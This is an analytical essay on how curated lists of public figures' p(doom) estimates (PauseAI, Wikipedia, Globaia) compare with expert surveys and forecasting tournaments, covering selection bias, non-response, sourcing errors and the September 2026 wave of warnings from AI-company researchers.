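# Curated p(doom) Lists Compared with Expert Surveys: Selection Bias and Source Quality

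## What p(doom) figures are and how they are collected

A p(doom) figure is a person's stated probability, usually given as a percentage, that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put it at 20%, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, above 95%. People differ in what they count as doom and over what period, so two people who give the same percentage may hold quite different views.

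Campaign groups, Wikipedia editors and news outlets compile p(doom) figures from named people. Researchers ask similar questions of AI scientists in surveys and of forecasters in tournaments, and mostly get far lower answers. Writers cite both kinds of figure as expert opinion, so readers who want to know how worried the field is find very different answers.

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term "p(doom)" in May 2009, in a comment on LessWrong. The site is the main discussion forum of the rationalist community, whose members take a strong interest in probability and in risks from AI. Tyler was a sceptic. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that frightening forecasts win attention. He used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause.

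For years the term p(doom) stayed among rationalists and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. By December of that year the New York Times was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk (2026) objects to that phrase in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Shendruk wrote this in September 2026, a week after Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set off another round of news coverage by putting the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

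Shendruk objects that nobody has measured or calculated anything. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so the figure is "a hunch with a percent sign". Hinton, who gives 10% to 20%, made a similar point to CNN, saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Shendruk also dismisses averages, because combining baseless numbers yields "a single baseless number". That may well be right if the average is used to forecast extinction, but an average can still accurately measure what a group of people believe, just as a poll on who will win an election measures voters' expectations whatever the result. Its accuracy as a measurement depends on who answered and what question they were answering.

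### Three ways of collecting figures

A curated list collects p(doom) figures from named people whom the compilers choose without a sampling rule. When a compiler notices that someone has mentioned a number in a podcast, an interview or a post, they add the name, the number and a link. Readers can check the statement and judge how much the speaker knows, but the list does not show how the people on it compare with everyone else in the field, most of whom have never given a number in public.

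In a sampled survey, researchers first decide which group's opinions they want, then invite people by a fixed rule and ask many of them identically worded questions. The largest series of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace, who leads it, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. The published results show the distribution of answers without names, so readers can see the group's views but cannot weigh any one person's reasons.

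In a forecasting tournament, fewer people spend much longer on each answer, and the organisers reward good answers. The most relevant example here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, who had top-ranked accuracy records in earlier geopolitical tournaments. Those records cover only short time horizons, as the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Nobody can check a forecast about the year 2100 for decades, so the organisers scored the long-range answers partly on how well each participant predicted what the others would say. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues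 (2025) found that four months of discussion moved neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially towards the other side.

### Who runs the lists

The best-known list outside Wikipedia is PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. PauseAI is a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In May 2026 its page had entries for 22 named people, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the top to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, near the bottom. It also listed four group averages from surveys and the XPT, and five non-AI comparisons, such as a gunshot wound to the chest and one round of Russian roulette. The compilers link each percentage to its source, include sceptics, and warn that people use different definitions and often leave the time horizon unstated. But the page is plainly meant to win support for the campaign. The compilers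 end by telling readers that, however high their own p(doom), they probably agree that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future, and by asking them to join PauseAI.

Wikipedia's article on P(doom), which volunteers write and anyone may edit, includes a table of people's estimates. The table is meant for reference and is not tied to a campaign. In late 2026 it listed 39 people, most with a date, nearly all with a citation, and some with a footnote on what the speaker meant. The article gives the mean and median of the 2023 ESPAI in its introduction, separately from the table.

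Globaia, a non-profit that visualises data about global change, publishes a chart of individual and survey figures as part of *How It Could Go*, its page on possible AI futures. The chart has the strictest stated inclusion rule of the three. Its compilers plot a value only if they can trace it to the person's own words. A separate band shows people who have voiced concern without giving a number. Marker shapes distinguish four outcomes that speakers may have in mind: AI kills everyone, it ends or permanently subjugates humanity, people lose control of it, or things simply go very badly.

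The chart also compares p(doom) with the safety limits that societies set for other technologies. Those limits are often yearly rates, so Globaia converts a probability P of disaster by 2100 into a constant yearly risk p over 75 years with the formula 1 − P = (1 − p)^75. The chance of avoiding disaster for the whole period equals the chance of avoiding it in one year, raised to the 75th power. A 3% risk by 2100 becomes about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the 1 in 10,000 that Globaia gives as the limit for a single dam. The conversion works only for forecasts with a date, which many listed figures lack.

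Other writers repeat the figures from these pages. In an article for the news site Axios, Scribner links to PauseAI's page when telling readers that the odds depend on whom they ask, then gives figures for a handful of famous people. Shendruk prints a table of five people's figures, from Sam Altman of OpenAI (above 0%) to Yudkowsky. Academic writers use the lists too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces "expert estimates" with the 14.4% mean from the 2023 ESPAI, then gives the figures of eleven named people as the range of individual estimates, citing Wikipedia and PauseAI among others. Six of the eleven are above the survey's mean and only two are clearly below it, but a reader could easily take them for a cross-section of the researchers surveyed.

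### What the choice of people does to the numbers

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 would answer 2% if asked for their p(doom) and 100 would answer 50%. These 1,000 are the target population, the whole group whose opinion we want to know. Their mean answer is 6.8%, while the median, the middle answer when all are sorted by size, is 2%. The worried minority raises the mean but doesn't affect the median. If all 100 answered 99% instead, the mean would rise to 11.7% and the median would still be 2%.

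Suppose someone compiles a list of publicly stated figures. Worried researchers talk about the subject more, so 15 of the 100 worried researchers have stated a figure in public, against 5 of the other 900. The list has 20 names, with a mean of 38% and a median of 50%. Every entry is correct, but the list badly misrepresents the field because the people on it differ in opinion from the target population, an error called selection bias. A longer list does not correct this, since 30 worried researchers and 10 unworried ones would give the same mean and median.

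A survey team would start with a sampling frame, the list from which it chooses people to invite. Suppose the team can find email addresses for 800 of the 1,000 researchers, with the same nine-to-one split, and that 108 of the 720 unworried researchers and 24 of the 80 worried ones reply. The response rate, the share of invited people who take part, is 132 out of 800, or 16.5%. The median reply is 2%, which is correct, but the mean is 10.7%, about four points too high, because the worried researchers were twice as likely to reply. This is called non-response bias, a form of selection bias in which people who answer differ from those who do not. If both groups had replied at the same low rate, the mean would have been correct.

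The sampling frame for the actual 2023 survey was researchers who had published at those six venues, and 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. They acknowledge that the results could be off if participants' opinions differed systematically from those of non-participants. As in the example, the survey would probably overstate concern if concerned researchers were more likely to respond, but the response rate alone can't show whether they were.

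Audiences can give very different answers from researchers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for the audience before the event, against 16.2% for 1,321 researchers. The median was between 40% and 60% for the audience and 5% for the researchers. Selection probably explains some of the gap, since people who attend a talk about extinction are an unusual group. Part of it may also be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented, because the Harvard question added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI and offered ranges where the researchers had typed in a number. Timing may also have contributed, since the audience answered more than two years later,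 after AI had become much more capable.

### The headline results

The table below compares Wikipedia's list with the 2023 ESPAI and the XPT. The averages for Wikipedia's list are approximate because they use the midpoint of each range, or the stated limit where a person gave only an upper or lower one. The ESPAI row uses the question about the next 100 years, which is closest to the XPT's horizon of 2100. For the newer ESPAI round of December 2024, Globaia reports a median of 10% from 1,580 researchers. That is double the 2023 figure, but the question had no date. The XPT medians come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute.

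The superforecasters and the AI experts in the XPT answered the same question, but their estimates were almost eight times apart, so wording cannot explain all the gaps between figures. The outcomes in the other rows do differ, and the tournament's is the narrowest.

| Source | Whose figures | Number of people | Outcome and period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia's P(doom) table, late 2026 | Named people chosen by volunteer editors | 39 | Varies from person to person | Median about 18%, mean about 34%; range from 0% to 99.999999% |
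| ESPAI 2023 | Researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues | 655 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| XPT 2022, superforecasters | Forecasters with top-ranked accuracy records | 88 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| XPT 2022, AI experts | Tournament participants with expertise in AI | 29 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Median 3% |

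## Who gets onto a list and who is left out

Thousands of people do research on AI, but only a few dozen have an entry on a p(doom) list. To get one, a person must have thought about the question, accept that it deserves a number, and state that number publicly where compilers will find it. The compilers must then consider the person notable, and later editors must keep the entry. Each step favors some opinions over others.

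Modest differences at individual steps can multiply into a large one. Suppose a field has nine unworried researchers for every worried one, and the worried are twice as likely to get through at three of the six steps. They are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely to end up on the list, which will have eight worried people for every nine unworried ones. The worried make up 10% of the field but 47% of the list.

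### From an opinion to an entry

People who suspect that AI could kill everyone have a good reason to study the question, and some build careers on it. Those who find the idea silly mostly get on with other work. So people who have thought hard about p(doom) are likely to be more worried than people who haven't, and of the six filters this is the one whose direction is easiest to be sure of. (The worry may be well founded, since study can raise a person's estimate as well as follow from it.)

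The effect of requiring a number is harder to judge. Percentages come naturally to rationalists, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. Worry about AI is common among rationalists, so requiring a number probably admits more worried people than unworried ones. But it also excludes worried people who distrust such figures.

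A researcher who puts the risk at 40% has an urgent reason to tell people, while one who puts it at 1% seldom mentions it except when asked by an interviewer or replying to someone more alarmed. But a high figure can make the speaker look like a crank, which may keep some worried researchers quiet. Any guess about which effect is stronger would be unreliable, because the people who stay silent leave no record.

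Compilers find most figures in podcasts, posts on X and English-language news. Shows about AI risk attract guests who care about it, which again favours the worried. However, a host who asks every guest for a figure will also get one from people who would never have volunteered it. The podcast host Lex Fridman gave his own estimate as 10% while interviewing Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who is not in Wikipedia's table.

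Choosing people by fame does not obviously favor high or low estimates. Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for their work on neural networks, are both famous enough to be listed, and they disagree sharply about extinction. Selection by fame also brings in people from outside the field, such as Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and the live streamer Destiny, while leaving out nearly everyone who publishes AI research.

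How editing affects the balance is unclear. A June 2025 copy of Wikipedia's article, hosted on a site run by PrivacyTools, cites a lecture by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who dismisses talk of AI doom. By December 2026, Sutton was not in the table. One missing name is little evidence of the editors' leanings, and they may have objected to the source.

### The people on two lists

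The table below sorts the people on both lists by main occupation, using Wikipedia's table as it stood on 5 December 2026. Each person has one category, though a few could fit another. Max Tegmark, for instance, is a physicist and machine-learning researcher, but he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

| Main occupation | Wikipedia | PauseAI | People in Wikipedia's table |
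| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety researchers | 7 | 3 | Christiano, Critch, Hubinger, Irving, Krueger, Leike, Yampolskiy |
| Present or former heads of organisations that work on AI risk or fund such work | 6 | 5 | Hendrycks, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo, Leahy, Tegmark, Yudkowsky |
| AI researchers who made their names outside safety | 4 | 3 | Bengio, Duvenaud, Hinton, LeCun |
| Founders and heads of AI companies | 7 | 3 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg, Mann, Mostaque, Musk |
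| Other technology entrepreneurs and investors | 3 | 3 | Andreessen, Buterin, Shear |
| Other computer scientists and software engineers | 3 | 0 | 15 (a pseudonym), Aaronson, Booch |
| Philosophers | 2 | 0 | MacAskill, Ord |
| Journalists, writers, podcasters and streamers | 6 | 3 | Destiny, Fridman, Mowshowitz, Newton, Roose, Silver |
| Others | 1 | 2 | Khan |
| Total | 39 | 22 | |

A third of the people in Wikipedia's table, 13 of 39, are safety researchers or have led organisations concerned with AI risk. Their median estimate is 75%, compared with 10% for the other 26 people, if we take the midpoint of each range and the stated limit where there is only one. Twelve of the 13 are at 50% or above. The exception is Hubinger, whose "more than 10%" is a lower bound that covers only the next ten years. Three of the other 26 are at 50% or above: David Duvenaud, Emad Mostaque and Zvi Mowshowitz.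 Moving a few borderline people between categories would not change these results much.

Only four of the 39 are AI researchers who became known for work outside safety. Three are the Turing Award winners, and the fourth, Duvenaud, is a Toronto professor who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic.

Eighteen of the 22 people on PauseAI's list are also in Wikipedia's table. The other four are the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma. The campaign's list and Wikipedia's table have similar shares of high estimates. If Wikipedia's figures are used for the people on both, nine of PauseAI's 22 are at 50% or above, compared with 15 of Wikipedia's 39. Low estimates are rarer on PauseAI's list, where only LeCun is at 5% or below. Wikipedia's table has nine such people, including Altman and Demis Hassabis of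 Google DeepMind, who have said only that their figure is above zero.

PauseAI's page ranks those four group averages and five comparisons together with the individuals. One of the comparisons, ten pulls of the trigger at Russian roulette, is between Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety. Nine people are listed above the first group average. Each average takes up one line, so the answers of hundreds of machine-learning researchers get as much room as Meindertsma's own estimate.

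### How lists feed one another

Compilers often draw on the same few places. The podcast Doom Debates is the source for four of Wikipedia's rows: the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (12%), the safety researcher Andrew Critch (85%), Destiny (5%) and Duvenaud (85%). Its host, Liron Shapira, is very worried about AI and asks guests for their p(doom). In August 2025, according to a copy of the article hosted by Sizzltek, Wikipedia also cited a tweet by Shapira for the figure of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Shapira's choice of guests helps determine who has a row, but the podcast does not simply push every number up, since the four guests' figures range from 5% to 85%.

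For Roman Yampolskiy's figure of 99.999999%, Wikipedia's editors cite a March 2024 tweet in which he gave that number and linked to PauseAI's page, apparently in response to it. In April the figure appeared in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. That article also puts LeCun below 0.01%, in words very close to those on PauseAI's page, and Wikipedia's editors now cite it for LeCun's row. LeCun's figure most likely passed from PauseAI to TechRadar and then to Wikipedia, so the matching entries on Wikipedia and PauseAI probably come from a single claim.

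### The September 2026 wave

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

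According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

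The warning followed similar ones that summer. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, later reported nearly 1,400 signatories. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control them.

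Hubinger replied to Coxon within an hour and a half. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe" that AI could wipe out humanity. He put the chance of that happening in the next ten years above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

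More statements followed over the next two days. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the worry was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

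Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a longstanding alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano expected humanity to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment, and thought most people could then die.

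A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, accepted Coxon's account of what people at the companies think but not the prediction itself (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). He argued that such people have technical expertise but not necessarily a broad understanding of how the world works. He wrote that nobody he had read had explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human.

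Few of the people who backed Coxon gave a percentage. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current "frankly terrifying pace". Wikipedia's table gained a row for Hubinger, dated 8 September. It also has a row for 15, the software engineer who founded the AI voice site 15.ai and gave a figure below 1% two days after Coxon's post. It has no row for Wolfe, or for Coxon, whose quoted posts contain no figure.

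### Why a wave is not a sample

The news outlets that rounded up these statements often chose people for their answers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) promised nine AI experts "warning it could kill us all very soon", which excluded any expert who thought the chance was one in a thousand. For The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, the editors put one question to five experts and printed every answer. Three said no. Five is a tiny sample, and the editors picked it, but unworried experts could be included.

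Nobody knows how many employees read Coxon's post and disagreed, or agreed and said nothing. A handful of supportive replies could appear whether a tenth of the staff shared the worry or nearly all of them did. It is also easier to agree with a colleague's warning than to tell a frightened public that the colleague is wrong. Many of the replies came from employees of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the company has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so it has probably attracted unusually worried employees.

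The statements were also not independent, since Hubinger was answering Coxon and Wolfe was answering Hubinger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A true warning can set off a cascade as easily as a false one, but the amount of agreement is poor evidence of how many people would have agreed if asked privately beforehand.

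How far a post spread depended heavily on timing. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made a similar complaint about safety, had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, with a warning that the world was in peril, reached about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks growing public hostility to data centres helps explain the difference, since by September many people were ready to hear bad news about AI.

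Reporters also added older numbers to their stories. Axios cited Hubinger's new estimate alongside Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and Amodei's 25% from the previous year. This was useful background, but it may have led some readers to think that several people had independently reached alarming estimates that week.

The statements about colleagues were probably the most informative. Marks and Wang described people who had not posted, which tells us more about general opinion inside the companies than another personal estimate would. Marcus seems about right in taking Coxon's testimony as evidence that such thinking is common at the companies but "presumably not universal". But people tend to know colleagues who think as they do, and a safety researcher mostly knows other safety researchers. An anonymous poll of all staff would be much better evidence.

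### Who is missing

The largest group missing from the lists is ordinary researchers who publish AI papers. Grace and colleagues reached 2,778 of them in 2023, and those who answered the extinction question had to give a number because they were asked for one. The survey also covered topics such as when AI would write a best-selling novel (IT Brew, 2024), so a researcher could have taken part without any particular interest in doom. Hardly any of these researchers would post a p(doom) on X, and many may not have had one before the survey.

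Researchers who speak mainly to audiences outside the English-speaking world are missing too. Wikipedia's sources for individual figures are English-language articles, recordings and posts, and nobody in its table works for a Chinese university or company. A Chinese professor who gave a figure on a Chinese podcast would probably not appear on any of these lists. It is hard to say whether including such people would raise or lower the figures.

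Some people reject the question. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to what they call pseudo-quantification. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Neither basis exists for estimating the risk of extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on the numbers. Neither of them appears on either list. Listing them at 0% would be wrong, because people who think a probability is unknowable have not said that it is low.

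Leaving out people who refuse to give a number probably makes the lists more alarming, since many of them are sceptics. It also hides a disagreement that can't be expressed as a percentage. Globaia's chart is a partial exception because it has a band for people who haven't given a number, but it includes only those who have voiced concern.

Some of the most worried people also dislike the question. Yudkowsky, who is near the top of both lists, wants people to stop using the term "p(doom)". In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that the number serves socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He thinks pressing people for it makes it harder for them to think about the factual questions that should come first. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person believes would prevent extinction. Two people who both say 30% could answer that question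 entirely differently.

The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also objects to p(doom). Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* condemns the habit of "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" and questions whether the numbers are close to reality, but still presents experts' figures as reports of a genuine emergency. Compilers can list people who object to p(doom) as long as they can find a figure to attach to the name.

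### Low figures and softened ones

Wikipedia's table includes people who put the risk at or near zero, so its compilers did not want only alarming numbers. It lists Andreessen at 0% and the software engineer Grady Booch at about 0%. Booch compared the risk to the chance that all the oxygen in the room would move into one corner and suffocate him. LeCun, at below 0.01%, thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. The press also covers people who dismiss the risk. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported LeCun's dismissal of the danger three weeks after Coxon's resignation.

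These entries show that people with low figures can be included, at least if they are famous and the figure is extreme. Moderately low figures are much rarer. By the midpoint rule above, only one person in Wikipedia's table (15) falls between LeCun's 0.01% and 5%. Altman and Hassabis might also belong there, but "above zero" could mean almost any probability. In the 2023 ESPAI, at least half of the answers were 5% or lower, compared with nine of the 39 in the table. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but a researcher who thinks the chance is 1% or 2% seems very unlikely to be listed.

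The listed people may also be more worried than they admit. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is plausible, since an executive can say 10% and still seem sober and responsible, but would have to explain after saying 60% why the company is still building AI. If Coxon is right, some of the figures on the lists are lower than what the speakers believe.

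Critics suspect that AI companies instead exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them. Marcus thinks investors put in billions more each time someone in the industry warns of extinction. Coxon had little to gain this way. He told Axios he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity vested. Drake Thomas, who still works there, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. These statements make a marketing stunt less likely in these two cases, but they are not evidence of how executives choose their numbers.

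If people soften their figures in public, similar people should give higher ones anonymously, so anonymous surveys offer a rough test. A 2021 anonymous survey of 44 AI safety researchers, whose mean is on PauseAI's page, produced higher figures than most of the estimates previously published by people in the same circles. But three other anonymous surveys produced notably lower figures, so the evidence for softening is weak. In any case, softening would not cancel out the selection of worried people, because a list can include too many of them even if each understates the worry.

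## What the listed numbers rest on

Wikipedia's editors cite sources for the figures in their table, so readers can compare an entry with what the person said. The table below groups the sources cited on 5 December 2026 by kind. Christiano and Yampolskiy each have two kinds of source and appear under the more direct one.

| Kind of source | People | Whose figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Podcast, video or interview transcript | 15 | Aaronson, Altman, Buterin, Critch, Destiny, Duvenaud, Fridman, Hassabis, Hinton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leahy, MacAskill, Mann, Mowshowitz |
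| News or magazine article | 15 | Amodei, Andreessen, Bengio, Booch, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Khan, LeCun, Leike, Musk, Newton, Ord, Roose, Shear, Yudkowsky |
| Post on X | 5 | 15, Irving, Mostaque, Tegmark, Yampolskiy |
| The person's own longer writing | 4 | Christiano, Karnofsky, Legg, Silver |

About half the figures come from conversations or short posts, and only four come from longer pieces the person wrote. The editors point to the exact moment or passage for eight of the 15 recordings and transcripts. For the other seven, a reader has to search the whole conversation.

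Of the 15 people whose figures come from articles, six (Booch, Hendrycks, Leike, Newton, Roose and Yudkowsky) have the same source, Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023), which is itself a roundup of well-known people's figures. The article came out on 7 December 2023, and Wikipedia's editors give that date for Booch and Hendrycks. For Leike they give 12 July 2023, probably because somebody swapped the day and month in 07/12.

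That slip does little harm. Comparing other entries with the original words turns up more serious problems.

### Changed outcomes

Christiano's entry is 50%. In April 2023 he wrote a post to clear up confusion about numbers he had given on a podcast, and answered several versions of the question separately. He put the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of three parts:

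- 22% for an AI takeover;
- 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war;
- 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia.

Christiano also put the chance that most humans die within those ten years at 20%, made up of 11% from a takeover and the same 9% from other causes. By his estimates, most people would survive the decade in about half of takeovers.

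Wikipedia's 50% for Christiano is a rounded figure for the broadest outcome in his post. A compiler interested only in mass death could have taken 20% from the same post. Wikipedia's editors explain this in a footnote, but they describe the 20% as the chance of human extinction, whereas Christiano meant the death of more than half of humanity. He also warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

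Amodei's figure is vaguer. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him on stage in September 2025 for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably speaking loosely. Windows Central wrote of "a 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all", although he hadn't said that everyone would die. Wikipedia cites the Axios report for a range of 10–25%, but Axios mentioned only the 25%.

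Compilers sometimes note which outcome a figure refers to, but the note later disappears. PauseAI explained on an earlier version of its list that Buterin's figure "specifically means AI takeover", but the current version has no such note. Wikipedia's table gives 12% for Buterin and omits the chance of extinction by 2050, at least 9%, that he gave on the podcast cited for the 12%.

The website of If Anyone Builds It quotes Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, at about 20% in a collection of comments on catastrophe. But the interviewer had asked for the probability that Krakovna would personally die from AI before 2100.

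### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton has two figures in Wikipedia's table, and both are accurate. At a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, a group that evaluates AI models, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He arrived at 10–20% after taking account of the opinions of everyone he knows. Wikipedia's editors call the first figure his "independent impression" and the second his "all-things-considered" estimate.

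Most news reports use Hinton's lower range. Yudkowsky and Soares's website gives only the higher figure, labelled as his personal estimate. Someone who had read only one of these sources could easily conclude that the other had misquoted him.

Which of Hinton's two figures is better depends on its use. The 10–20% figure is his best forecast, since he considered more evidence to reach it, including other people's judgement. The higher figure is more suitable for combining with other experts' estimates, because the lower one already includes some of their opinions and averaging would count them twice.

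Reports also differ on what the 10–20% refers to. TechSpot quoted Hinton giving it as the chance that "these things will take over". The Conversation described it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. TechRadar reported that he put the chance of AI wiping us out within 20 years at 10%. Hinton may have said different things on different occasions, but a takeover is not the same as extinction, as Christiano's breakdown shows.

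### Missing conditions and time limits

Wikipedia's editors record a deadline for the estimates of only four of the 39 people, including Christiano, Hubinger and Yampolskiy. The table below lists seven entries and what each person was estimating, as far as the editors' footnotes or the person's original words show it.

| Person | Entry | Outcome | Period or condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | <1% | Humans are extinct because of AI | By 2100, allowing for human intervention |
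| Hubinger | >10% | Human extinction | Within ten years of 2026 |
| Christiano | 50% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Legg | 5–50% | Human extinction through badly made AI | Within about a year of human-level AI |
| Irving | 50% | Not specified | If someone creates artificial superintelligence |
| Aaronson | 5–50% | Humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role | None; the range depends on the definition of doom |
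| Amodei | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

The first two people clearly disagree, since both were estimating extinction and 15 gave a much lower figure despite allowing far more time. But Amodei and 15 might agree about extinction, because someone could expect a 25% chance of a terrible future and still think that humanity will almost certainly survive it.

Irving's 50% is conditional on someone creating superintelligence. If the chance of that this century were 60%, his estimate would imply a 30% risk this century (0.6 × 0.5). Legg's range is also conditional, in his case on human-level AI existing, but Wikipedia's editors don't mention this. He gave the range in written answers in 2011 and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

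People also make different assumptions about how hard humanity will try to prevent disaster. Christiano's 22% for a takeover allowed for realistic efforts, and he said he might put it at 50% if governments made no effort. PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, gives 40%, and PauseAI explains that the other 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so his figure is partly a forecast of whether his own campaign will succeed. He presumably thinks the risk is much higher than 40% if nobody pauses.

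Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to single p(doom) figures because people can give the same high number for different reasons. One person may think the world can't prevent catastrophe, while another thinks it can but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if everyone mistakes the second view for the first, people could give up on preventing a disaster that was entirely preventable. They would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society.

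Surveys avoid some of this confusion because everyone who gets a question sees the same wording, while a list's compilers have to work with whatever the speaker said.

### Remarks turned into numbers

Some entries come from people who never gave a figure. Karnofsky's 10–90% is from an August 2022 post about how to align transformative AI if it arrived very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone "highly confident" that AI would or would not take over in that scenario, meaning anyone with odds under 10% or over 90%. We can infer that he would have rejected 5% and 95%, but he didn't give his own estimate. Wikipedia quotes the passage in a footnote, but its table presents 10–90% like any other range.

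A better source for Karnofsky is Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. Wiblin reports that Karnofsky put roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity remains reckless. That estimate is at least Karnofsky's own, although it is conditional on continued recklessness.

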